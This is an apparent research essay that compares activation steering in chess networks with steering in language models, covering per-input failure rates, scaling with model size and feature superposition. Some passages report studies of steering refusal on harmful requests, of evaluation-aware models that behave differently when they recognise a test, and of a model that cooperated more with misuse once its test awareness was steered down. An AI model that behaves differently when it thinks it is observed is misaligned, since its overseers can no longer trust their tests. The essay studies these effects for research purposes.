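The closest match with chess is that steering produced large gains where the unsteered network was performing far below its best. Adding the skill vector closed about half the gap between Chess-GPT's play after random moves and its normal play. He and colleagues found that steering closed 71% to 102% of the gap on GSM8K between direct answers and answers with a chain-of-thought prompt. When the model already had that prompt, steering added an average of only 1.9 points, much as the skill vector added only 2.7 points to the larger Chess-GPT's win rate from the normal starting position.

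Suppressing the reasoning features also lowered accuracy, even with the chain-of-thought prompt. This matches the effect of subtracting the skill vector, though general damage to the network could explain some of the loss in both cases.

The labels behind the vectors are less alike. Karvonen sorted games by the players' ratings, which describe the player rather than the quality of any particular move. Højer's and Sinii's groups used correct answers, He's group used two kinds of prompt, and Venhoff's group used a stronger model's reasoning. *Label-free steering* (2026) trains vectors without an answer key, using a reward calculated from the model's own outputs. None of the labels used for language models describes how competent a writer is. Those vectors could therefore work without changing any estimate of competence, so their success doesn't test Karvonen's proposed mechanism.

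Both the mechanism and the vector built from experts' and novices' writing therefore remain untested. To test them, researchers could collect experts' and novices' explanations of the same problems, keeping only those that reach the right answer so that the vector does not just encode correctness. They would then add the vector to a model already given a chain-of-thought prompt and test it on subjects the explanations do not cover. If adding the vector raised accuracy and subtracting it lowered accuracy, while random vectors of the same length did neither, the result would be much closer to Karvonen's than any existing result is.

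## How often does a steering vector fail on a particular input?

The accuracy gains from steering language models are averages over many questions, just as Chess-GPT's gains are averages over thousands of games. A vector that helps on average may do nothing for the particular input a user cares about, or may push the model the wrong way.

### Two vectors with the same average

Suppose a researcher tests a vector on ten questions, each with two possible answers. The model gives each answer a logit, the raw score that it later converts into a probability. The researcher takes the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracts the logit of the other answer. Steering raises this difference by 2 on seven questions and lowers it by 1 on the other three, so the average change is

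(7 × 2 − 3 × 1) / 10 = 1.1

A second vector raises the difference by 1.1 on all ten questions, so it has the same average. If the model was undecided on every question before steering, the first vector raises the probability of the intended answer from 50% to 88% on seven questions and lowers it to 27% on three. The second raises it to 75% on all ten. Someone who needs the behaviour every time would want the second vector, but couldn't identify it from the averages alone.

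### Forty sets of questions

Tan and colleagues were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies from input to input. They used 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions that a language model had written to test other models' personalities, opinions and risky tendencies. For each dataset, they built one vector for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and another for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 chat model, then tested each vector on questions they had held back.

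To calculate steerability, they measured the logit difference m at seven multipliers λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. Because the multipliers are symmetrical around zero, the slope of the fitted line is

s = Σ λ·m(λ) / Σ λ² = (1/7) Σ λ·m(λ)

A dataset's steerability is the average of the slopes for its individual questions, so it can be positive even when many of the slopes are negative. A question with a negative slope is *anti-steerable*: steering more strongly towards the behaviour moves the model towards the opposite answer.

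Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. The slopes usually formed a single cluster when their median was high, but often formed two when it was low, sometimes with one cluster below zero. The slopes for questions about taking a small reward now or a larger one later formed two clusters.

Part of the explanation is a bias towards particular answer tokens. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether "A" or "B" (or "Yes" or "No") stood for the behaviour, so the vector should not have favoured either. Even so, some datasets were easier to steer when the intended answer was "A" and others when it was "B". A simple model shows how much damage this can do. Let b be the vector's effect on the behaviour and t its effect in favour of "A":

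effect = b + t if the intended answer is "A"

effect = b − t if the intended answer is "B"

With equal numbers of each, the average effect is b. If b is 0.5 and t is 1, half the questions move by 1.5 in the right direction and the other half move by 0.5 in the wrong direction. The effects then form two clusters, and 50% of inputs are anti-steerable even though the average effect is positive.

This bias differs from a model's ordinary preference for answering "A", which changes where the line starts but not how steeply it rises, so correcting for that preference doesn't help. The bias explains much of the variation on some datasets, but on others most of the variation remains unexplained.

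The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769 (1 would mean the same order in both). But this correlation compares dataset averages, so the same questions may not fail in both models, and two models are a small sample.

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering was weaker on average with these instructions, and the vectors transferred best between prompts that already made the unsteered model behave similarly. Chess-GPT's skill vector, by contrast, came from ordinary games but had its largest effect after random moves, though that result is little evidence of how consistently it worked.

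### Later counts of failures

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of training prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The prompts included the answer token, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, a few worked examples, or some combination of these. All seven kinds produced vectors that worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on single inputs, and no kind was clearly the best.

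*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer version of this work, measures how often steering fails in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 across 36 datasets. It counts an input as anti-steerable if adding the vector once (λ = 1) lowers the logit difference. Depending on the kind of training prompt, 29% to 43% of inputs were anti-steerable. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. The thesis attributes much of the difference between datasets to how the training examples are arranged in activation space.

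*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering failed on about a quarter of prompts at ordinary strengths. The paper calls these prompts anti-steerable too, but it uses the term for any prompt whose logit difference did not shift meaningfully, including those that hardly moved at all. A multiplier of 8 shifted almost every prompt, but the text often became incoherent or off-topic.

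Failures on single inputs also have different causes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely next token is not the intended one, and sorts the failures into four types. The most common type makes up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the family of tasks. In these cases, the prompt's activation already points away from the steering direction, which the paper interprets as the model not representing the concept for that prompt. In another 10% to 27% of failures, small disturbances to the activations have large effects, and steering achieves almost nothing. A further 10% to 35% look like successes internally, but the intended token ranks second to fifth. Slightly stronger steering might fix some of this last group, but it would be unlikely to help where the model lacks the concept.

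### Strength and longer answers

Two larger studies of written answers are less precise about single inputs than the multiple-choice tests but cover more kinds of behaviour.

Bas and Novak tested steering vectors on 50 behaviours in five groups and found that they worked better for personality traits than for imitating public figures. Steering scored slightly higher than an ordinary prompt on undesirable behaviours such as deception and manipulation (71.3 to 69.4 out of 100), but much lower on stock characters such as pirates and vegans (67.1 to 88.7). The gap varied far more between individual behaviours. Steering scored over 60 points higher than the prompt at making the model hallucinate, but 40 to 60 points lower for roles such as a doctor.

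As steering strength increased from 1 to 20, the score for the target trait typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout. This complicates the idea of an anti-steerable input because, if individual inputs follow the same curve, the slope for a single input can be positive across low strengths and negative across high ones. If inputs also peak at different strengths, any fixed strength will be too weak for some and too strong for others.

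Bas and Novak used 1,000 test prompts for each behaviour, enough to show how the effect varied between prompts, but they report averages. They also treated refusals and cases where the judge gave no clear score as missing data. If steering caused some of those cases, the averages leave out some of its failures.

Braun and colleagues (2026) steered 13 models from three families as they wrote summaries, usually of 250 articles per setting. Steering changed the summaries' topic, sentiment and readability. It hardly changed their toxicity until the strength exceeded about 2, probably because of the models' safety training, and above that strength text quality fell sharply in every model.

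They report the spread of scores as well as the average. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama summarizing news, sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was as follows:

| Steering strength | Average sentiment | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.55 | 0.3 |
| −1 | −0.30 | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.1 |

At strength 1, the average score rises by 0.28, which is small compared with the spread of 0.5. If the spreads are standard deviations and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random steered summary would be more positive than a random unsteered one only about 65% of the time at strength 1, and about 96% of the time at strength 2.

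These percentages compare summaries of different articles, some of which report worse news than others. The share of articles whose own summary became more positive could be considerably higher, but measuring it would require comparing each article's summaries with and without steering. The readability results are clearer evidence that steering can fail on particular inputs. Steering towards simpler text lowered the average difficulty score from 6.00 to 4.94 at strength 1, but at strength 2 the average rose to 5.40 and the spread doubled from 2.8 to 5.7. Some summaries must have become much harder to read, or so broken that the score meant little.

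### What chess papers report about single positions

Most chess results are averages too, including Karvonen's figures for legal moves and games won. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) steered Maia-1500, a convolutional predecessor of Maia-2, towards the solutions of puzzles with three common tactics. The average log-probability of the right move rose by 0.403, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 1.5 in every puzzle. But tripling the probability in half the puzzles and cutting it by a quarter in the rest would give almost the same average. Their error ranges describe variation between repeated fits of the vector, not between puzzles.

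Jiao and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of steering on single positions by having a chess engine score each move that Maia-2 chose. Strengthening the relevant features cut blunders from 52.5% to 32.1% of moves and the average loss per move from 225 centipawns to 161. Strengthening random features cut blunders to 47.3%. On some measures, the results varied widely across the 71 concepts. The share of moves that failed to deal with the concept, for instance by leaving a threatened piece where it was, fell from 93.7% to 48.6%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between concepts. They don't report how much results varied across positions within a concept.

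Their test also limited how much harm steering could do. They took these measurements only at ratings where the unsteered Maia-2 chooses a wrong move, so steering could not replace a best move with a worse one. They also tuned the strength and the number of features separately for each concept and almost every rating.

Some chess results bear on individual positions. Karvonen's board edits led to about 98% legal moves when he chose the strength separately for each position, compared with 92% when he did not. Apart from any gain due to luck, this is what one would expect if different positions need different strengths. At the worst layers, the network made fewer legal moves with his edits than without them. In a language model, a vector with this effect would look anti-steerable on average, even though the problem would be how the researcher applied it.

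The clearest count of failures comes from Leela, where steering by Sandmann and colleagues gained 519 puzzle solutions and lost 129. Of the 648 puzzles whose result changed, the share that changed for the worse was

129 / 648 ≈ 20%

The losses are only 1.5% of the roughly 8,860 puzzles that Leela solved without steering. Both percentages understate how often steering made the right move less likely, because a puzzle counts as lost only if Leela's chosen move changes. In many other puzzles, the right move may have become less likely but remained Leela's top choice. Tan and colleagues would have counted those as anti-steerable.

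### More reliable, or less closely examined?

The published averages for board edits limit how many positions could have failed. Of the 25,000 moves in Karvonen's test of the larger network (five in each of 5,000 positions), about 2,000 were illegal on the edited board. If each illegal move came from a different position, 2,000 positions (40%) had one illegal move and four legal ones. If the illegal moves were concentrated in as few positions as possible, 400 positions (8%) had only illegal moves.

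Without an edit, about two moves in five are legal on the altered board. Suppose an edit fails if it does no better than that, which means at least three illegal moves out of five. The number of failures can then be at most

2,000 / 3 ≈ 667 positions, or 13%

The true number is probably lower, since some of the illegal moves must come from positions with only one or two of them. Even the maximum is well below the 29% to 43% of inputs that steering shifts in the wrong direction in Llama 2.

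Scores for Davis and colleagues' edits had a longer tail, with an average of 88.8% and a standard deviation of 19 points. Since no edit can score above 100%, some must have scored far below the average to produce that spread. For example, about a quarter of the edits could have scored 57% while the rest scored 100%.

Board edits therefore seem more reliable than typical steering of language models, but the comparison favours chess in two ways. A question counts as anti-steerable after even a small shift in the wrong direction, while a board edit counts as a failure here only if most of the sampled moves are illegal. The researcher also picks a different vector for each chess position, to match the piece and the square, whereas someone steering a language model towards honesty or flattery uses one vector for every question.

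Chess-GPT's skill vector is the fairer comparison because it is also the same for every input. Its average results are consistent with very different failure rates. The larger network's small gain from the normal starting position could have come from the vector making every move slightly better, or from it improving 55% of moves and worsening 45%. Pairing games with and without steering wouldn't settle this, because the positions differ once the steered network plays a different move. The chess results therefore don't show that the skill vector is more reliable than language-model steering vectors, and its effects on individual inputs have been studied less.

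There is also reason to expect failures. The Leela vector shifted play towards bold moves over safe ones, which helps in puzzles solved by a sacrifice but hurts when a quiet move is best. The skill vector may similarly contain habits of strong players that suit most positions but not all, much as some steering vectors for language models shift answers towards the letter "A".

### Measuring the skill vector one position at a time

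No published chess study reports the distribution of a skill vector's effects over single positions, although an engine could supply it. The measurement would start with positions from games that the network has not seen, some from ordinary play and some after random moves. In each position x, the researcher would calculate the probability p that the network gives to every legal move, with the vector at strength α. Chess-GPT writes moves one character at a time, so a move's probability is the product of the probabilities of its characters. Stockfish would then rate the position after each move, and the Lichess formula would convert that rating into a chance of winning, W. The expected quality of the network's play in the position is

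V(x, α) = Σ p(move | x, α) · W(move), summed over the legal moves

and the effect of the vector is

Δ(x) = V(x, α) − V(x, 0)

Researchers would rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 and separately report the share lost to illegal moves. Because this method uses probabilities instead of sampled moves, Δ would contain no sampling noise. It would still contain errors in Stockfish's ratings, and in many positions several moves are about equally good. Researchers should therefore count a position as harmed only if Δ is below a small negative threshold, such as −1 percentage point.

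With about 30 legal moves per position, 10,000 positions need about 300,000 ratings. At a tenth of a second each, the ratings take a little over eight hours on one processor.

Repeating the calculation at several positive and negative strengths would give a slope for each position, the same quantity that Tan and colleagues calculated for each question. The vector would have to act on the same layers at every strength. In the larger network, Karvonen got his best results by adding the vector at layers 11 to 15 but subtracting it at layers 1 to 15, so his two settings can't be used to calculate a single slope.

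A chess test would match the multiple-choice tests more closely if it compared two moves in each position, the best one and a mistake that weaker players often make. The difference between the moves' log-probabilities corresponds to the difference between two answers' logits. Random vectors of the same length would provide a baseline, since even they will help in some positions and hurt in others.

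If the skill vector pushed the wrong way in about 5% of positions, chess steering would be more dependable than most steering of language models. If the figure were near a third, the vector would fail about as often as steering vectors do in Llama 2, and Chess-GPT's win rates would have averaged over those failures. Researchers could then sort the positions where the vector pushed the wrong way by the kind of move that was best, such as a capture, a check or a quiet move, to find out whether the vector favours one kind regardless of the position.

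## Does steering weaken as models grow?

The two Chess-GPT networks have 25 and 50 million parameters, while many language models are more than a thousand times larger. If steering weakens as models grow, the chess results overstate how well the same methods work in large language models.

Karvonen's tests are the only comparison of model sizes in chess. Board edits worked slightly better in the larger network, with 92.0% legal moves compared with 90.4% in the smaller one. After random openings, the skill vector also helped the larger network more, multiplying its win rate by 2.6, compared with 2 for the smaller one, possibly because the larger network had more unused ability. From the normal starting position, the smaller network gained more.

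Two networks are too few to establish a trend, and these two have the same width and differ only in depth. Karvonen also tuned the edits separately for each network, so the 1.6-point gap between them could just mean that he found better settings for one than for the other.

### Refusal in Llama 2

The best-known evidence that steering weakens comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They applied contrastive activation addition to the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each test question contained a harmful request, such as help with stealing money, and offered a refusal and a compliant reply as answers. They added a refusal vector at every token of one layer, measured how much the rate of refusal changed, and repeated this for every layer. The largest changes came about 40% of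 the way through each model. To these peaks they fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak change, as a fraction of 1. The curve gives these values:

| Parameters | Peak change |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.208 |
| 13 billion | 0.091 |
| 70 billion | 0.081 |
| 0.05 billion (the larger Chess-GPT) | 2.431 |

Nearly all of the decline happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters. From 13 to 70 billion, the effect falls by only one percentage point.

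The value for Chess-GPT is impossible because a refusal rate can't change by more than 1, that is, from never to always. The curve exceeds this limit for every model below about 2.3 billion parameters. Ali and colleagues fitted a formula with three adjustable constants to three models, so it can pass through all three points whether or not the true relationship is exponential. A power law of the form a + bx^(−c) can pass through the same points, but it gives a value in the tens of millions for a model of Chess-GPT's size. The data provide no evidence about models that small, or about chess.

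Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after the layer where it enters. Their experiment doesn't test this, and the larger models may instead have assigned higher probability to their original answers. Suppose a vector lowers the logit difference between refusing and complying by 2. A model that would refuse with 82% probability drops to 38%, while one that would refuse with 99.3% probability drops only to 95.3%. The logit shift is the same, but the drop in refusal probability is eleven times smaller in the second model. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and if that training worked better on the larger ones, steering would look weaker in them.

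### What counts as an equal push?

Comparing steering across model sizes also requires a definition of equally strong steering. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, showed that the result depends heavily on this definition. They steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. When they used an unscaled vector, a fixed multiplier and a fixed layer, the probability of the intended word rose steadily with model size, the opposite of the trend in Llama 2.

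But the same multiplier moved the activations by anything from 12% to 27% of their length, with no regular relation to size. Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction c of the activation's own length:

x′ = x + c‖x‖ · v/‖v‖

They also applied a stricter test. A concept passes if its vector favours the intended word over a control word, the control word's vector does the reverse, and random vectors do neither. The table shows the percentage of concepts that passed, first at a layer and strength fixed in advance, then at settings chosen on one group of concepts and tested on another:

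| Parameters (billions) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer and strength | 50 | 88 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Settings chosen on other concepts | 71 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 75 |

The first row could be read as a collapse with size, while the second shows no clear trend. The two rows come from tests that also differ in other ways, so the figures for a single model aren't directly comparable. Wu and colleagues also measured the average effect as a difference in log-probability between the two words. It grew by 0.31 with each doubling of size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). Over the whole range of about four and a half doublings, that interval corresponds to anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3, so the data are consistent with a substantial rise but not with a large fall.

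The same problem may explain a result that seems to favour large models. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on questions like those used to build the vectors. Steering made the intended answers more likely at strengths up to about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one, and the peak effect was the same in both. They describe the larger model's curve as a stretched version of the smaller one's. One would expect this if the larger model's activation vectors were longer, because each unit of strength would then be a smaller change relative to them.

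Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage from steering better, because the 70-billion-parameter model's answers stayed coherent at higher steering strengths. They also used that model to judge coherence, including that of its own answers. Their results on the MMLU exam suggest the opposite. At a strength of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the smaller model's score rose by 3.7% and the larger model's fell by 8.4%.

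Other comparisons of two model sizes also give conflicting results. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared text generated by OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters under 16 combinations of data set and steering method. The smaller model did significantly better in eight combinations and the larger in two, on a score that combined success, coherence and variety.

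*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering refusal failed less often in the larger of two Gemma 2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, 12 of 100 sparse-autoencoder features failed to reach the target effect at any strength tried, compared with 2 of 75 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Both tests used layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but less than halfway through the larger. Steering two layers deeper in the smaller model raised its failure rate to 27%, so depth could account for the whole difference.

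### A false answer in Gemma 3

One way to avoid the problem of units is to try many strengths and check whether any changes the behaviour before the model breaks down. The 2026 forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* did this with Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is, and the aim was to make them answer "owl" instead of the correct answer, "falcon". The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about caracaras. Damage to the models was measured with five simple Python problems.

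The smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they gave the false answer, "owl", and could still write code. The larger models became incoherent before they gave that answer. Only the three smallest models were tested on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, and the usable range shrank on those as well as the models grew.

This experiment is very small, with one question for the largest models and three for the rest. Commenters objected that it used the crudest form of steering, and recommended more layers and more varied questions. One suggested that larger models might represent concepts in more complex shapes, so that pushing their activations in a straight line takes them into regions they never normally reach. Another had used a different method, which works through the model's weights, to steer Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters,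 and had seen no clear limit with size.

The post's author conceded that false facts may be unusually hard to steer towards and that a lack of skill at steering may have contributed, but still found the difference between model sizes worrying. The author favors the explanation that larger models recall facts through stronger circuits spread over more layers, with more backups if one fails. If so, the result applies more to well-known facts than to traits such as flattery. The result is also relevant to the chess comparison, because a board edit makes the network act on something false about the game.

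### Recovering in mid-answer

A model may also drift off topic under steering and then correct itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical tasks while strengthening an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every token. In one case, they asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

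This model restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in about half of those, so it recovered in 3.8% of its answers. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart.

The model can restart its answer without detecting the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of a derailed answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Evidently the model can detect the problem from the text of the answer, and the vector interferes with the correction.

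The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues found that steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with nothing before it, 30.4 after a relevant passage that the model had written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. Relevant text therefore helps the model stay on topic, but it accounts for only about half of the improvement. The corrective wording may give a stronger cue than ordinary relevant text, or some internal process may counteract the steering vector.

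Recovery can't explain the decline in Llama 2, because a multiple-choice answer ends before the model can correct itself. Recovery is also too rare to weaken steering much on average, although an instruction to get back on track raised the rate of restarts to 31.7%. The test counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss a smaller model that returned to the topic without saying so.

McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. They also steered the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, 41% of the way through its layers, and the other four between 48% and 62%. This left the largest model more layers in which to respond to the steering.

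### Steering in the largest models

Wu and colleagues found that steering still had significant effects in all five models they tested with 24 to 72 billion parameters. But they used a coarser search for these models, which come from different families, so the effect sizes can't show whether steering weakens as models grow.

The most advanced commercial models also provide some evidence, though their developers rarely publish parameter counts. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Anthropic's researchers found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affected its behaviour. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes steering an early version of the model to make it less aware that it was being tested. The researchers built three contrastive vectors, one of them from prompts in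 which an AI agent does or doesn't recognize a test, and subtracted each at every layer.

When steered, the model less often mentioned being tested and behaved somewhat worse, mainly by cooperating more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Vectors built from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no significant ones. The steering strength was a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, about the highest possible before the model's output became odd. That is a narrow range, but finding out whether it has narrowed with size would require the same test on smaller models.

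Anthropic also planned to use steering in a product. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a June 2026 announcement that listed steering vectors among the methods for limiting Claude Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models. Users would not have been able to tell when these limits applied, and the company withdrew the plan within 48 hours, after a strongly negative reaction. The plan suggests that Anthropic expected steering to work in its strongest public model, but it isn't a measurement of how well steering works there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes reading the model's activations to find thoughts it hadn't put into words, but its section on model internals reports no steering experiment.

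### Separating size from what grows with it

A larger language model usually differs from a smaller one in more than parameter count. It may have learned from more varied text, gone through more post-training, and come to store the same information in more places. Any of these differences could change how it responds to a steering vector.

Further training can greatly affect steering even when model size stays fixed. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (2026), compared two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with the same architecture, one trained to follow instructions and the other to copy a stronger model's written reasoning. Each test question had a tempting wrong answer, such as one that ignores how common something is. Steering the first model along a probe's direction changed how often it chose these answers, from 31% at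 one extreme to 69% at the other. In the second model, the rate varied by only 5 percentage points with no consistent pattern, although probes could still read the relevant distinction from its activations.

If the second model had been larger, the result would have looked like an effect of size. Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to one simple kind of steering and acknowledge that recalibrating the strength or steering at several layers might work. Further training doesn't always interfere with steering. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then suppressed that difference with a vector built from the model before this training.

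Redundancy is harder to isolate because it may be part of how size affects steering. In Othello-GPT, a later layer undid Li and colleagues' edit until they repeated it at several layers. A deeper network has more layers that could undo an edit. If redundancy is why steering weakens, single-layer edits should weaken much faster than many-layer edits as networks get deeper. Ali and colleagues and McKenzie's group steered one layer at a time, while Anthropic's researchers steered all layers.

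The closest thing to a controlled comparison uses Pythia, a family of language models that learned from the same text in the same order and had no chat training. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested five sizes on 23 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia:

| Parameters | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the intended word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

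The steering effect more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, but the whole increase comes between the smallest model and the next one, at 410 million parameters. The effect then falls before returning to the same level at 6.9 billion. These results don't suggest that size alone weakens steering, at least for single words and up to about 7 billion parameters. The smallest model may respond less because it has learned some of the concepts poorly.

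Chess would allow a cleaner test, because researchers could train networks with 10 million, 30 million, 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters on the same games in the same order, with several random starting points for each size. Chess-GPT's two networks differ only in depth, so one series would add layers and another would widen the activations. Karvonen's 50-million-parameter network took 38 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards. If training time grows in proportion to parameters, a billion-parameter network would need about a month to train on the same amount of text with the same cards.

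For each network, the researchers would express steering strength as a fraction of activation length, choose the layer and strength on one set of games, and test them on another. They would do this separately for single-layer and multi-layer edits. Board edits suit this test because unedited networks of every size should score about the same on the altered board.

Larger networks would also play better, which would make the skill vector's effect harder to compare across sizes. A network that wins 95% of its games has little room to improve, so each size would need to play against a Stockfish level that beats it about half the time. Researchers could also compare networks at equal strength by using versions of the larger ones saved earlier in training.

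If board edits worked equally well in chess models from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, size alone would be unlikely to explain why steering failed in a language model of similar scale. Researchers could then change one chess model in two separate steps, first adding ordinary text to its training data, then rewarding it for winning. If steering weakened at either step, they would have identified a cause that comparisons such as the one in Llama 2 can't separate from size.

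## Are chess features unusually easy to separate?

A language model has much more to represent than a chess network, even one of the same size. Every game in Chess-GPT's training data takes place on the same board under the same rules, and predicting moves well requires knowing what is on each square. Training therefore rewards the network for accurately representing a few hundred well-defined variables. A language model must fit people, places, grammar, tone and a vast number of other things into activations of a few thousand numbers. Its concepts may have to share directions, so a steering vector meant for one would also change others. If chess networks largely avoid this problem, their steering results may be a poor guide to language models.

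### More features than dimensions

Researchers call this kind of sharing *superposition*. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe it with a simple model in which each activation h is a sum of feature directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, which is often zero. If every direction has length 1, projecting h onto w₁ gives

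w₁·h = f₁ + f₂(w₁·w₂) + … + fₙ(w₁·wₙ)

The terms after f₁ are interference from other features. The interference disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but a 512-dimensional space has only 512 such directions. The side effects of board edits suggest that interference affects steering too.

Interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time, since absent features add nothing to the sum. A network can store two rare features in a single number, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. A simple nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero then recovers both almost perfectly. According to Shi and colleagues, any linear readout misses at least half the variation in each feature. Probes and steering vectors are linear, so they can fail on a concept that the network itself uses.

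### How crowded is a chess network?

Karvonen's probes have 13 directions for each of 64 squares, or 832 in total, but the activations have only 512 dimensions. Some of the 832 are redundant, because a square that holds none of the 12 kinds of piece must be empty, and pawns never stand on the first or last rank. That leaves 64 × 12 − 32 = 736 combinations of piece and square. If each has its own direction, some of the directions must overlap, and the network also has to represent other things, such as the players' skill.

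The overlap that this forces is small, however. For N directions in d dimensions, the typical overlap (the root mean square of the cosines between them) is at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

which is 0.027 for 832 directions in 512 dimensions. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the other pawns became blurred, probably because related features overlap by more than this minimum. If the directions in chess are built from shared parts, as Lee and colleagues found in Othello, 832 overstates how many independent directions the board needs.

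The number of concepts doesn't clearly make chess features easier to separate, either. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by 1/√d, however many there are. This is 0.044 in Chess-GPT's 512 dimensions and only 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The number of features present at once matters more, because their interference adds up. For k equally strong features with random directions, the interference is about √(k/d). For a chess position with 32 pieces, this is √(32/512) = 0.25. Llama would need about 256 equally strong features at a single token to have as much interference. It may well have that many, but nobody has a reliable list of a language model's features to count.

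Some variables in game networks are easy to separate. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), researchers trained a linear probe to read the contents of each square, with 99.4% accuracy. They then removed the directions the probe used from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, which is chance for three labels. The network evidently had no second copy of the square's contents that a linear probe could read at that layer.

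Narrow training doesn't make every feature this easy to separate. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a transformer on random games on a 6 × 6 Othello board. Representing the board takes at most 108 directions (three labels for each of 36 squares), fewer than the network's 128 dimensions. Zhang split each MLP's computation into sparse features and checked which matched simple rules about the game. In the first layer, 58.1% matched almost perfectly, compared with only 1.8% in the last layer. Part of the decline comes from gaps in the list of rules, which had no adequate description for 13% to 20% of the features.

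A stronger chess network also spreads some information over several places. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that all encode that a bishop on d3 controls h7. The network gave the queen move that relies on this bishop a probability of 28.75%. Blocking the information that all three features received from d3 lowered that probability only to 23.35%. Pushing strongly against the three features' directions lowered it to 0.7%.

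*MetaOthello* (2026) tested a slightly broader domain by training a single transformer on several versions of Othello and comparing the probe directions for the same squares under different rules. Between the classic game and one variant, the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and later layers, so the network mostly reused one set of board directions for both games. If language models reuse directions for related topics, they need fewer directions, but it becomes harder to change a concept in one topic alone.

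### Measuring separation in language models

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the training examples that would explain why steering Llama 2 worked on some of their 36 datasets and not on others. They first measured agreement, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of examples. In the six datasets that were easiest to steer, the differences pointed largely the same way as the vector, while in the six hardest they were scattered, and some were at right angles to it.

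They also measured how well the positive and negative examples separate along the line that joins their averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives the formula:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the line, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, the ones a vector moves the wrong way.

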